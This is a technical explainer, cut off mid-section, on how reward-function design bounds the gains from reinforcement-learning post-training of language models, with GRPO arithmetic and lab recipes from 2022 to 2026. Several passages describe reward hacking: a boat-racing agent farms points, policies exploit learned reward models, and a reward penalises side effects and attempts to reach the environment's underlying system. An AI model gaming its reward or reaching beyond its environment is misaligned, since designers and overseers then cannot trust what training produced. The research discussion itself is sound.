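# How far reward-function design bounds gains from post-training of AI models

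## What does the reward function do in post-training?

Developers first pretrain a large language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a huge body of text. The resulting base model captures a lot of information about the world and can continue almost any document, but it does not reliably follow instructions or carry a problem through to an answer. All training after this stage is called post-training, and much of it today is reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, a reward function gives each answer a numerical score, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers disagree about how far the design of the reward function limits the gains from this process.

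### From base model to policy

OpenAI's InstructGPT was the first large-scale use of this kind of training on a language model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes three stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate good answers that contractors had written, using about 13,000 prompts. The objective was still to predict the next token, but on a curated set of prompts and responses. Contractors then ranked rival outputs for 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained a scoring network on the rankings. The last stage, reinforcement learning, used 31,000 prompts without human labels.

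In reinforcement learning, a reward function scores whatever the model produces, so nobody has to supply a good answer as they do in supervised fine-tuning. The model can therefore, in principle, learn to produce better answers than the best demonstration anyone wrote.

In each training step, the system draws a batch of prompts and samples several complete responses, called rollouts, to each. The policy is the model being trained, viewed as a probability distribution over responses. The reward function scores every rollout. For each rollout, the algorithm computes a small change to the model's parameters that would make it more likely, then multiplies that change by a weight called the advantage, which is positive if the rollout scored above the average it is compared with and negative if it scored below. The system applies the sum of these changes and repeats the process with the slightly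 different policy. Developers may continue this for a long time on little data. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* contrasts the one or two passes of ordinary fine-tuning with hundreds or thousands of passes over the same few problems.

A rollout can run to thousands of tokens. Usually it earns one number, at the end.

### Where the number comes from

One common source is a reward model, a neural network that takes in a prompt and a response and outputs a score. Its training data are comparisons, in which a person (or another language model) looks at two responses to the same prompt and picks the better. To get from choices to scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) sets out as follows, with r(A) for the score of response A:

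P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

If A and B have equal scores, each is equally likely to win. If A leads by one point, it wins about 73% of the time, and if it leads by two, about 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the choices people made as probable as possible under this formula.

The predicted preference between two responses depends only on the difference between their scores. Adding ten points to the score of every response to a given prompt doesn't change the predicted preferences. *Direct Preference Optimization* proves that it doesn't change the policy that training ideally ends with either. A reward model's scores can therefore rank answers to one question without showing whether even the best of them is good. The preference labels are also noisy. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. When the preferences come from people,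 training on this kind of reward is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

The other common source of reward is a verifier, an automatic check of correctness. Lambert gives the example of a prompt that asks for the sum of the primes below 20. A short program extracts the final answer from the response and returns 1 if it is 77 and 0 otherwise. For a coding task, the verifier runs the submitted function against unit tests and gives a reward either only if all of them pass or in proportion to how many pass. Training with these rewards is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

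A check of this kind can fail a correct answer because its format is unexpected. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, changed its training tasks to suit the reward by rewriting mathematics problems so that every answer was an integer. Where the original answer had the form (a + √b)/c, the new problem asked for a + b + c.

An LLM judge falls between these two sources. It is a language model that grades another model's output, sometimes against a written list of criteria (a rubric). Since 2022, a growing number of post-training recipes have combined all three.

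### Reward minus a penalty

The usual objective has two terms. For prompts x and responses y, training tries to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(policy ‖ reference)

The first term is the expected reward, averaged over prompts and over the policy's own responses. The second penalizes the policy for moving away from a reference, normally a frozen copy of the model from the start of reinforcement learning. KL divergence measures that movement. It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as the policy shifts probability to responses that were unlikely under the reference. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. *Direct Preference Optimization* gives two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only on text like the text it was trained on, and without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. The same divergence appears in formal limits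 on how much reward training can gain.

This objective has an exact solution, which real training only approximates. Under the ideal policy, each response's probability is its probability under the reference multiplied by exp(r/β), then rescaled so that the total is one. For example, if the reference gives correct answers 1% of the time, the reward is 1 for correct and 0 for wrong, and β is 0.2, then each correct answer's probability is multiplied by e⁵, about 148, and after rescaling the policy is right 60% of the time. If β is halved, it is right more than 99% of the time. But a response with zero probability under the reference stays at zero whatever its reward, and the ratio between the probabilities of two responses with equal rewards stays the same as under the reference.

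*DAPO* drops the KL penalty, which keeps a model close to its starting point, on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from there anyway. Its reward came from checking answers, so there was no learned reward model whose scores could become less reliable as the model moved.

### One update, with eight rollouts

A widely used algorithm for this is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Earlier methods trained a second network, often as large as the policy, to estimate how well a response should be expected to score. GRPO does without it. It samples a group of rollouts for the same prompt (64 in the original work) and compares them with one another:

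advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If the verifier passes two of eight rollouts, the rewards are two ones and six zeros, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each correct rollout then has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The advantages always sum to zero. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) derives a simpler formula for pass-or-fail rewards, in which a correct rollout's advantage is the square root of the number of wrong rollouts divided by the number of correct ones, here √(6/2) = 1.73.

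| Correct out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong | Sum of positive advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 2.65 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 3.46 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 4.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none | 0 |

A lone success gets a heavy weight, even if it was a lucky guess. The overall signal peaks when half the group succeeds, which agrees with the analysis in *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026). Scoring answers +1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0, as *DAPO* does, doesn't change the last three columns, because the formula removes the mean and scale of the rewards and keeps only the pattern of differences within the group.

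When all eight rollouts for a prompt receive the same reward, the formula for the advantage divides zero by zero. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) follows standard practice and sets the advantage to zero. The prompt's rewards then contribute nothing to the update, even though generating the rollouts used computing.

The same arithmetic applies to any distinction that the score leaves out. Suppose one of the two correct rollouts reasoned soundly and the other reached 77 through two errors that cancelled out. Both get +1.73, so the update does not favour the first. Over many prompts, sound reasoning will probably reach the right answer more often, and training will then favour it indirectly, but only because the difference affects the score.

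Groups in which every answer gets the same reward are common. If a model solves a problem once in a hundred tries, all the answers in a group of eight will be wrong 92% of the time, and all the answers in a group of 64 will be wrong 53% of the time. *DAPO* found that the share of prompts with every rollout correct kept rising during training. It therefore discarded uniform groups and kept sampling until the batch was full. This was the last in a series of changes, and it raised the system's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 42% to 50%. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that the filter tends to discard both very hard and very easy prompts. This narrows training to problems of medium difficulty, which may limit how far the model improves at the edge of its abilities.

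*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) tried to measure how much the missing signal harms performance. Across training checkpoints, the share of problems with no correct rollout correlated at −0.86 with relative performance. This is weaker evidence of harm than it looks, because a worse model will fail more problems outright whether or not the missing signal holds it back.

### What the model could already do

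Because training can only reinforce rollouts that the policy actually produces, researchers need a measure of what lies within its reach. The common one is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, estimate it by drawing n samples, counting the c that pass, and computing

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

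where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of possible k-sized draws that contain no success. If 50 of 200 samples pass, pass@1 is 0.25 and pass@10 is about 0.95. Their code model, Codex, which is now of historical interest, solved 28.8% of a set of programming problems with one sample each and 70.2% with a hundred. The gap between those two numbers is roughly what reinforcement learning has to work with, as it tries to turn an occasional success into a dependable one.

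Coverage is the more general idea of how much probability a model already gives to good responses before reinforcement learning begins. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) consider responses drawn from a policy that does the task well. They measure how often the pretrained model gives such a response at most 1/N of the probability that the good policy gives it. The less often this happens, the better the coverage. They prove that good coverage in this sense is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling to work, where one draws N responses and keeps the highest-scoring. For methods such as GRPO, they say only that some form of coverage is probably necessary and that the theory is less developed.

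### How much the score reveals, and about what

A sparse reward depends only on final success, while a dense reward also credits partial progress, so two failed rollouts can receive different scores. A process reward model can provide a dense reward by scoring the intermediate steps of a solution. *DeepSeekMath* describes a version of GRPO that uses one. Each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores of the steps that end at or after it, so an error late in a solution does not erase the credit for a good beginning.

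A dense reward can produce much larger gains than a sparse one. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a single AIME problem that it solved about 4% of the time. With a sparse reward, its success rate rose to 10.2%. With a dense reward, in which an LLM judge gave credit for reaching any of five intermediate results, it rose to 92.2%. However, this was only one problem, and the researchers had prepared the intermediate results from a known solution. Few real tasks come with such milestones. The dense reward was also not enough for a version of the model that they had first trained away from the right answer. That version scored 0% under both rewards, although it earned more partial credit under the dense one.

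In their survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out that each component added to make a reward denser takes expertise to specify and gives the policy one more thing to exploit. Understanding this exploitation requires distinguishing the proxy reward, which is the score that training uses, from the true reward, which is the quality the designers want. No training run has direct access to the true reward. Reward hacking occurs when a policy earns a high proxy reward without doing what the designers intended. Overoptimization occurs when training pushes so hard on the proxy that the true reward stops rising or starts to fall.

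### What it means for a reward to bound gains

Yang and colleagues conclude that the reward function "sets the ceiling for any RL-trained policy". Their reasons are that a badly specified reward can cause bias, unintended behaviour or difficult optimisation, but only some of these problems impose a ceiling.

A reward may slow learning without limiting how well the model eventually performs. Clay and colleagues also trained several models to produce one particular film quotation. Under a sparse reward, a model that already produced it 3.5% of the time made no visible progress for about 40 steps, then climbed to 99.9%.

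The reward function may also lower a model's final performance. A smaller model that started at about 0.5% reached only 10% with the sparse reward, against nearly 50% with a dense one that measured how close the text came to the quotation. Longer training might have closed some of that gap, and with a finite budget it is often hard to tell whether a run is slow or has reached its limit. The dense reward also capped performance for models that had already practised the quotation. They finished lower with it than with the sparse reward, probably because it also gave credit for near misses.

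A reward can also point training at the wrong goal. In a boat-racing game that Yang and colleagues describe, the agent received points for collecting items as well as for winning, and it learned to circle a small area endlessly, collecting the same items. It learned quickly and scored highly, and a stronger optimiser would have made the problem worse.

Finally, a reward may omit parts of a task. Unit tests don't reward readable code, and an answer check doesn't reward a clear explanation. In these cases, the proxy and the true reward can rise together throughout training, while the unscored qualities improve only by chance, if at all.

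When training stalls, the reward is only one possible cause. In the earlier example of eight wrong answers, partial credit would break the tie by changing the reward. But a better base model might have solved the problem once or twice, a larger compute budget would have allowed 64 rollouts, and a better supply of tasks would have offered a problem within the model's reach. Any of these four changes could restart learning. To show that reward design limits the gains, researchers have to show that improving it helps more than putting the same effort into the base model, the compute or the tasks.

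## How has reward design changed since 2022?

In 2022, a single neural network supplied the whole reward for InstructGPT. Developers added learned scores and written rules until 2024, then discarded nearly all of them when training a new kind of reasoning model. The number of reward sources has since risen again, mainly because developers have added tasks that each come with their own verifier. In 2026, NVIDIA trained the open-weight model Nemotron 3 Super against 21 verifiers.

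We count anything about a response that can raise or lower its score as a signal. We exclude the KL penalty because it only measures distance from the starting model.

### Learned scores and written rules

InstructGPT's reward model had to fold everything its contractors cared about, from truthfulness to tone, into one number. Meta saw a problem with this when it trained Llama 2, a chat model that it released in July 2023. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, point out that helpfulness and safety sometimes conflict, which makes it hard for one network to predict both. They trained a separate reward model for each and joined the two with a threshold rule:

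- If the prompt came from a set likely to draw out unsafe answers, or if the safety score was below 0.15, the reward was the safety score.
- Otherwise, the reward was the helpfulness score.

Each response therefore received only one of the two scores. If Meta had added them together, a very useful answer could have scored well despite being dangerous.

OpenAI relied more on written rules. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) broke a safety policy into short true-or-false propositions about a response, such as that it apologises or that it lectures the user. A language model estimated the probability that each proposition was true. The researchers combined these probabilities into a score, using a linear formula with weights fitted to ranked examples, and added it to the score from an ordinary reward model during training. OpenAI took this approach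 because human labels for safety are expensive and go out of date whenever the policy changes, whereas staff can edit a proposition directly.

By mid-2024, the reward for a response to a sensitive request could depend on both a learned preference score and a list of weighted propositions.

### Checkers replace reward models

In November 2024, the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, published *Tülu 3*, in which Lambert, Morrison and colleagues gave RLVR its name. In the last stage of training, the model received 10 points if a program confirmed its answer and nothing otherwise. The prompts were school and competition mathematics problems and instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, a 2026 survey by Masud, Wasi and colleagues, includes an example of the practice from before it had this name: CodeRL, a 2022 system that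 rewarded generated programs for working correctly.

Two months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek applied the idea on a much larger scale. It trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero from a base model without supervised fine-tuning first. The rule-based reward had one part for a correct answer and another for placing the reasoning between designated markers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that accuracy on the 2024 AIME, with one attempt per problem, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

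DeepSeek left neural reward models out of this stage because the policy may learn to exploit them in large-scale reinforcement learning, and because retraining them takes more compute and complicates the pipeline. It also objected to process reward models in particular, because it is hard to define a single step in general reasoning and harder to judge whether a given step is right. Automatic labels were not good enough, and human labelling does not scale.

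Other work supports the objection about labels. Yang and colleagues recount that people annotated every step in PRM800K, the first large dataset of this kind. Later projects replaced the annotators with estimates, for example by sampling many continuations from a step and counting how often they reached the right answer. A comparison then found that these estimates were often worse labels than human annotations.

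The two-part reward did not score readability or language consistency, and R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages. For the released model, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the target language. This slightly lowered accuracy, but DeepSeek accepted the loss to make the reasoning more readable. A final stage kept the rule-based rewards for reasoning problems and brought back reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness on general prompts. In a later version of the report, DeepSeek explained that it used these preference rewards only for the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

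The same DeepSeek report describes both the company's simplest reward, which used two signals to train R1-Zero, and its return to a more complex one, which used five to train R1.

### More kinds of task in 2025

Alibaba's Qwen team followed a similar order in May 2025. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a reasoning stage with only 3,995 problems, each paired with a verifier, and a later general stage that covered more than 20 kinds of task, each with its own scoring criteria. The team scored some tasks with rules. Because a strict rule can reject a correct answer in an unexpected format, it scored others with a language model that compared the response with a reference answer. Where no reference answer existed, a reward model trained on human preferences gave the score.

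The Chinese company Moonshot AI combined verifiers with self-assessment in *Kimi K2* (2025). When a task has no checkable answer, the model judges its own responses against written criteria. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) extends reinforcement learning to text and images together, and *Kimi K3* (2026) highlights reinforcement learning across several domains.

*GLM-4.5* (2025), from the Chinese company Z.ai, combines rules, human preferences and AI judgements. It also describes a separate stage to remove faults such as repetition, mixed languages and broken formatting. These faults appeared in fewer than 1% of outputs, so a penalty for them would rarely have applied during ordinary training. Z.ai instead collected prompts that tended to trigger the faults and trained on those, so that the penalty would apply more often.

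A year after Tülu 3, the Allen Institute also expanded its own recipe in *Olmo 3* (2025), which trained a reasoning model on mathematics, code, precise instructions and general chat. It compared mathematical answers with known solutions, ran code against tests and used programs to check whether the model followed instructions. An LLM judge scored the chat responses, using a reference answer where one existed.

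### Twenty-one environments

NVIDIA's Nemotron models show how far this growth by task has gone. The company used to train on different tasks in separate stages, but from the Nemotron 3 family onwards it trained on all of them at once (*NVIDIA Nemotron 3*, 2025). *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes the company's first attempt at this, with the smallest model in the family.

*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a main stage with 21 environments and 37 datasets. An environment is a set of tasks and the software that carries out the model's actions and scores the result. The environments cover mathematics, code, science, safety, chat, puzzles, long documents and tool use. Formal proofs have their own verification environment, and one dataset of complex instructions uses a predetermined rubric.

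NVIDIA reports a total of more than 1.2 million rollouts. Each step of the main stage used 256 prompts with 16 responses each, or 4,096 rollouts. If all the rollouts came from this stage, that would be about 290 model updates and an average of roughly 57,000 rollouts per environment.

NVIDIA uses the figure of 21 for environments in one place, verifiers in another and environment configurations in a third. It does not mean that one formula adds up 21 scores for every response. Some of the verifiers also rely on models rather than fixed programs. NVIDIA's documentation for this stage, *Multi-Environment RLVR (Stages 1.1–1.3)*, lists three judge models: a large Qwen3 model that decides whether answers are equivalent and whether a response followed its instructions, a small model that evaluates safety, and a reward model that compares pairs of responses.

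NVIDIA describes a reward that mixed two aims for only 2% of prompts in this stage at first, and 1% later. These prompts were used to teach the model a low-effort mode, and their score depended on both correctness and the number of tokens generated.

NVIDIA trained on all its environments at once because it found that training on a single environment caused severe regressions on other benchmarks. This supports using a wide mix of tasks, but it is little evidence for or against making the reward for any one task elaborate.

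Two stages followed. In the first, the model repaired real software projects and received a binary reward based on tests. NVIDIA ran this stage separately because its slow rollouts would have held up other training. The second stage was RLHF with a learned reward model.

Later Nemotron models kept the same basic pattern. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) lists office work, web search and structured outputs among the targets of a single RLVR stage. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) adds RLHF to that stage, and each sample goes to the verifier or reward model for its environment. Individual rewards can still be very simple. One addition has 2,847 training problems from olympiad-level programming competitions, and each solution earns 1 if it gets full credit on its tests and 0 otherwise.

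### Separate specialists and a judge that is also the policy

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) combined reasoning, agent tasks and general prompts in one stage of reinforcement learning. Reasoning and agent tasks had a rule-based reward for the outcome, a length penalty and a reward for consistent language. For general prompts, a language model graded each answer against a rubric written for that prompt.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) replaces this mixed stage. DeepSeek first trained specialist models, each with prompts and rewards for its own domain. It then trained one final model to match the output probabilities of more than ten of these specialists on text the final model generated. DeepSeek argues that this largely avoids the performance loss that often comes with mixing domains in reinforcement learning.

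NVIDIA and DeepSeek both found that training a model for one task can worsen its performance on another. Neither solved this with a single reward formula for all tasks. Their reports do not show which approach is better, because the models also differ in size, data and much else.

The two companies agree more closely on what should replace the older kind of reward model. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) distinguishes discriminative reward models, which add a layer to a language model to output a number, from generative ones, which use the language model's ability to produce text. It lists several weaknesses of discriminative models, including that their scores come without an explanation and that training the extra layer can distort what the model learned in pretraining, which makes it less reliable on unfamiliar responses.

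Nemotron 3 Super's RLHF used a generative reward model that follows stated principles. DeepSeek-V4 replaces scalar reward models with a generative model guided by rubrics. The policy itself acts as this reward model, and reinforcement learning trains it both to generate responses and to judge them. According to DeepSeek, this needs only a small, varied set of human annotations, while a conventional reward model needs a great many.

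The table summarizes the recipes. For recipes that cover many tasks, the count gives the kinds of signal and the range of tasks, because only one or a few of the signals apply to most responses.

| Model | Date | Reward sources | Number of signals | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 2022 | Reward model trained on human rankings | 1 | Next-token prediction does not teach a model to follow instructions |
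| Llama 2 | July 2023 | Helpfulness model and safety model | 2, one per response | The two aims sometimes conflict |
| OpenAI's rule-based rewards | 2024 | Reward model and propositions graded by a language model | 1 plus a weighted list | Human safety labels are costly and go out of date |
| Tülu 3, last stage | November 2024 | Answer match or constraint check | 1 per prompt | A program can confirm correctness directly |
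| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | January 2025 | Rules for accuracy and format | 2 | Neural reward models invite hacking and need retraining |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | The same rules, language consistency, helpfulness and harmlessness models | 5, across two stages | Readable reasoning and better general behaviour |
| Qwen3 | May 2025 | Rules, judge with reference answer, preference model | 3 kinds, over 20 kinds of task | Rules are precise, but can reject correct answers |
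| *Kimi K2* | July 2025 | Verifiers and self-assessment against rubrics | 2 kinds, many tasks | Many tasks have no checkable answer |
| GLM-4.5 | August 2025 | Rules, human preferences, AI judgements | 3 kinds, several stages | Each source covers weaknesses in the others |
| Olmo 3 | November 2025 | Answer match, tests, constraint checks, LLM judge | 4 kinds, 4 domains | To extend RLVR beyond mathematics |
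| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | Outcome rules, length, language, rubric-guided judge | 4 kinds, one mixed stage | To train different abilities together without forgetting |
| *Nemotron 3 Super* | 2026 | Programs, judge models, generative reward model | 21 environments | Single-environment training caused regressions elsewhere |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | 2026 | Rules, tests, length penalties, policy as judge | 4 kinds, over 10 specialists | Conventional reward models need extensive annotation |

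### Source, granularity and aggregation

Masud and colleagues reviewed more than 50 papers on reinforcement learning for software, published between 2018 and 2025, and sorted the rewards in those papers along three axes.

The source of the reward signal may be a tool, such as a compiler or test suite, a comparison with a reference, such as how closely a generated summary matches one that a person wrote, or a learned evaluator, such as a reward model or judge. Unlike a test's result on a given program, a learned evaluator's scores can shift as the models change.

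Granularity is how much of the output each score covers, from a single token or line to a whole program or a long sequence of actions. Aggregation is how several signals become one reward. A developer can put the signals on a common scale and add them, or make one depend on another. Posterior-GRPO, for instance, rewards good reasoning only if the resulting program passes its tests.

The survey's main claim is that the task largely determines these choices. Tests should be the main reward when running them takes little compute. A fragment of code may not run, so code-completion systems compare it with a reference instead. Repairs to large software projects can be tested, but running the tests thousands of times takes a lot of compute, so some systems compare the repair with a known one instead. Code is unusually easy to check, so the three axes probably apply to other fields better than the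 survey's specific recommendations do.

Most of the change in recipes since 2022 has been along one axis, the source of the reward. InstructGPT used one learned evaluator, R1-Zero used only rules, and Nemotron 3 Super used learned evaluators, rules and comparisons with a reference. Those comparisons came from PivotRL, a technique that gives the model credit when its next action resembles the one an expert took at the same point.

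Reward granularity has changed much less. PivotRL scores single turns, but Yang and colleagues find that nearly all current methods still use the return on a complete rollout, although reinforcement learning has well-established alternatives. Aggregation has moved towards sending each prompt to its own checker.

### More terms or more tasks

There are therefore two ways for a reward system to grow. A developer can add terms to the reward for each response:

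R(x, y) = w₁r₁(x, y) + w₂r₂(x, y) + …

Or the developer can add tasks, each with a simple reward:

R(x, y) = rₖ(x, y), where k is the task that prompt x belongs to

With the first formula, someone has to choose the weights, and the signals trade off against each other in every response. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a short answer earns a bonus of 0.2. If all eight rollouts in a group are wrong and four of them are short, the mean reward is 0.1 and the standard deviation is also 0.1. GRPO then gives the short wrong answers an advantage of +1 and the long wrong answers −1, so the update is as strong as if half the group had solved the problem.

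The second formula avoids this kind of conflict because all the rollouts in a group have the same prompt and the same checker. The tasks can still interfere with one another through the model's shared parameters.

*What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) gives an example of how reward functions have gained terms. Its reward for tool use is the share of required criteria the model met, minus a penalty for prohibited content. If the model causes an unrequested side effect or changes something it was told to leave alone, the reward becomes 0.25c − 0.25, where c is the share of criteria met. A rollout that does everything asked but causes a side effect therefore scores 0, the same as one that achieves nothing and does no harm. An attempt to reach the system behind the environment scores −0.25. Training subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the standard deviation,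 so small differences in reward stay small.

Newer reward designs can also drop terms from earlier ones. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) largely copies the reward of DeepSeekMath-V2, a model for writing mathematical proofs, but sets the weight on the model's analysis of its own proof to zero. The training reward and evaluation score still improved rapidly, so training can make progress without this term, but testing whether the term would have helped would require a run that kept it.

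Most of the documented growth since early 2025 has come from adding tasks. NVIDIA, which ran 21 verifiers for one model, advises developers to start with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and to add intermediate rewards only where they measure real progress. It warns that too much partial credit can teach a model to optimise for the intermediate rewards instead of the task. It also suggests scoring 50 to 100 outputs by hand before training and correcting the reward wherever it differs from the hand scores.

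Counting reward terms can understate complexity when a rubric is used. If a judge applies ten criteria and returns one number, the count rises by one, although someone still had to write the ten criteria and decide how to weigh them. Some of the complexity that OpenAI once put into a formula may now be in the judge's instructions.

The distinction also affects how to interpret a gain, because a new environment brings new problems as well as a new way to score them. If the model then improves, the cause might be the checker, the problems or the extra training. Pan and colleagues add that the choice of algorithm, data preparation and sampling method all confound estimates of a reward's effect. The longer recipes of 2025 and 2026 are therefore weak evidence that better reward design produced the better models.

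### What closed laboratories leave out

The companies behind the leading closed models publish much less about their rewards. OpenAI's system card for o1, its first reasoning model, mentions large-scale reinforcement learning without describing the reward. Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 mentions verifiable rewards and generative reward models. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude 4 mentions human feedback and training based on written principles. None of these documents gives the number of reward signals, their weights, the judges' instructions or each signal's share of training.

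OpenAI's paper on rule-based rewards is much more specific, but it covers only safety behaviour. NVIDIA has released most of the environments it used for Nemotron 3 Super, so outsiders can read the scoring code. The public record of reward design since 2023 therefore mostly covers open models, and reward design for closed models may have changed differently.

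## Does a more elaborate reward produce a larger gain?

Few experiments change the reward and hold everything else fixed. In those that do, one well-chosen extra signal can help a lot. Further signals mostly improve the qualities they measure, and one bad signal can ruin a training run. How developers combine the signals also affects the result.

### Sums, gates and separate normalisation

The simplest way to combine signals is a weighted sum, which GRPO then normalises within each group of rollouts. This can erase useful differences. Suppose one pass-or-fail signal checks the answer, another checks the format, and a group has two rollouts. If the first rollout fails both checks and the second passes one, the totals are (0, 1). The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are (−1, +1). If the second rollout passes both checks, the totals are (0, 2) and the mean and standard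 deviation are both 1, so the advantages are again (−1, +1) and the second rollout gets no extra credit for passing both.

In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) pointed out this loss and proposed normalising each signal within the group before adding them. Under their method, (0, 1) still gives (−1, +1), but (0, 2) gives (−2, +2). (They report ±0.71 instead of ±1 because they use the sample standard deviation, which is larger in small groups.) A second normalisation across the whole batch keeps the overall scale steady, however many signals there are.

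The method recovers less than the paper claims. In its other example, three rollouts score (1, 1, 0) on one signal and (0, 0, 1) on the other, so every total is 1 and GRPO's advantages are all zero. The paper says normalising each signal separately would make them non-zero. But the second signal is one minus the first, so the normalised scores are opposites, and with equal weights they cancel and the advantages are still zero.

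A plain sum of reward signals also favours whichever signal varies most, as *Decomposer* (2026) notes. For example, *Two is better than one* (2026) combines a vote among clustered answers with a measure of the model's own certainty, and the two signals are on different scales. When the researchers added them before normalising, the certainty signal contributed roughly ten times as much to the gradient as the vote, and accuracy fell.

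Separate normalisation has the opposite fault, because it can magnify trivial differences. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues, 2026) used a length reward that varied only between 0.61 and about 0.76 among valid responses. If every rollout in a group has the correct format, the format reward provides no signal, but separate normalisation still scales the small differences in length reward up to full size.

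A gate counts one signal only if another is high enough, as in Posterior-GRPO. Masud and colleagues recommend gates for tasks such as code generation, normalised sums for tasks such as code completion, and a single signal for code search and bug localisation. *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (2026) proposes a softer rule than a gate. The secondary signal can always affect the score, but it can never lift a response that scores poorly on the main signal above one that scores well on it.

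### How much does the combining method matter?

Liu and colleagues tested their method on tool calling, in which a model has to call the right function with the right arguments. They compared summing two rewards with normalising each separately, using the same data and number of training steps for both. Over five runs, the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct rose from 17.9% before training to 30.2% with summed rewards and 32.8% with separately normalised ones. A 3-billion-parameter version rose from 31.9% to 39.2% and 40.9%, respectively. Training on the summed rewards therefore added 7 to 12 percentage points, and normalising the rewards separately added another 2 or 3.

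They also tried GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, which keeps (0, 1) and (0, 2) distinct. Accuracy was 29.3%, but the smaller model never learned the required format. The correctness reward ran from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1, so without the division, a group whose responses differed only in format produced a weak update. This may explain the failure.

In a second test, the model had to solve mathematics problems in at most 4,000 tokens. Staying within the limit was much easier than answering correctly, and the model learned to do that first, at the expense of correct answers. Cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.5 barely changed how often responses exceeded the limit. Using a gate worked better than reducing the weight. The table gives the results on the 2024 AIME for DeepSeek-R1-7B, a small model that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1.

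| Reward | Normalisation | Accuracy | Responses over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | none | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| Correctness plus length | after summing | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| Correctness plus length | separate | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Length counts only if correct | after summing | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| Length counts only if correct | separate | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Only the gate with separate normalisation finished above the starting accuracy. The comparison has no run that rewarded correctness alone, so it doesn't show how much the length reward lowered accuracy.

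Olaleye and colleagues found a smaller benefit from separate normalisation when they compared the two methods on tool calling. They scored held-out answers from 0 to 1, with partial credit. The summed reward scored slightly higher with two signals (0.479 to 0.474) and with four (0.519 to 0.516). Separate normalisation scored higher only with three signals (0.446 to 0.397), where the summed runs varied widely. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) lists separate normalisation among the ideas that failed in runs on one or a few GPUs. The method probably helps in some setups, but it isn't a dependable improvement.

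### Which added terms leave the goal unchanged?

Adding a term to a reward can change which behaviour is best, as the points for collecting items did in the boat-racing game. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) shows which added terms cannot do this.

Let s be the situation before a step and s′ the situation after it. For a language model, s is the prompt plus the text so far. Choose any function Φ, called a potential, that gives each situation a number. Then add to the reward for each step

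F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount on future rewards, which is usually 1 for language models. The theorem says that the best policies under the new reward are exactly the best policies under the old one. To see why, take γ = 1 and add up F over a whole rollout. Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel, and only the last potential minus the first remains. If every finished response has a potential of zero, the total is −Φ(prompt), which is the same for every response to that prompt.

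For example, let Φ count the intermediate results that a solution has reached. The model gets a point each time it reaches one and loses all these points when it finishes. This helps it learn sooner which steps make progress, but it can't raise its total reward by collecting intermediate results without solving the problem. If it abandons a result and reaches it again, it loses a point and then regains it, so repeating this adds nothing to its total.

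Conversely, any added term that does not have this form changes the best policy for some task and some original reward. Such a term may be harmless on a particular task, but that is not guaranteed.

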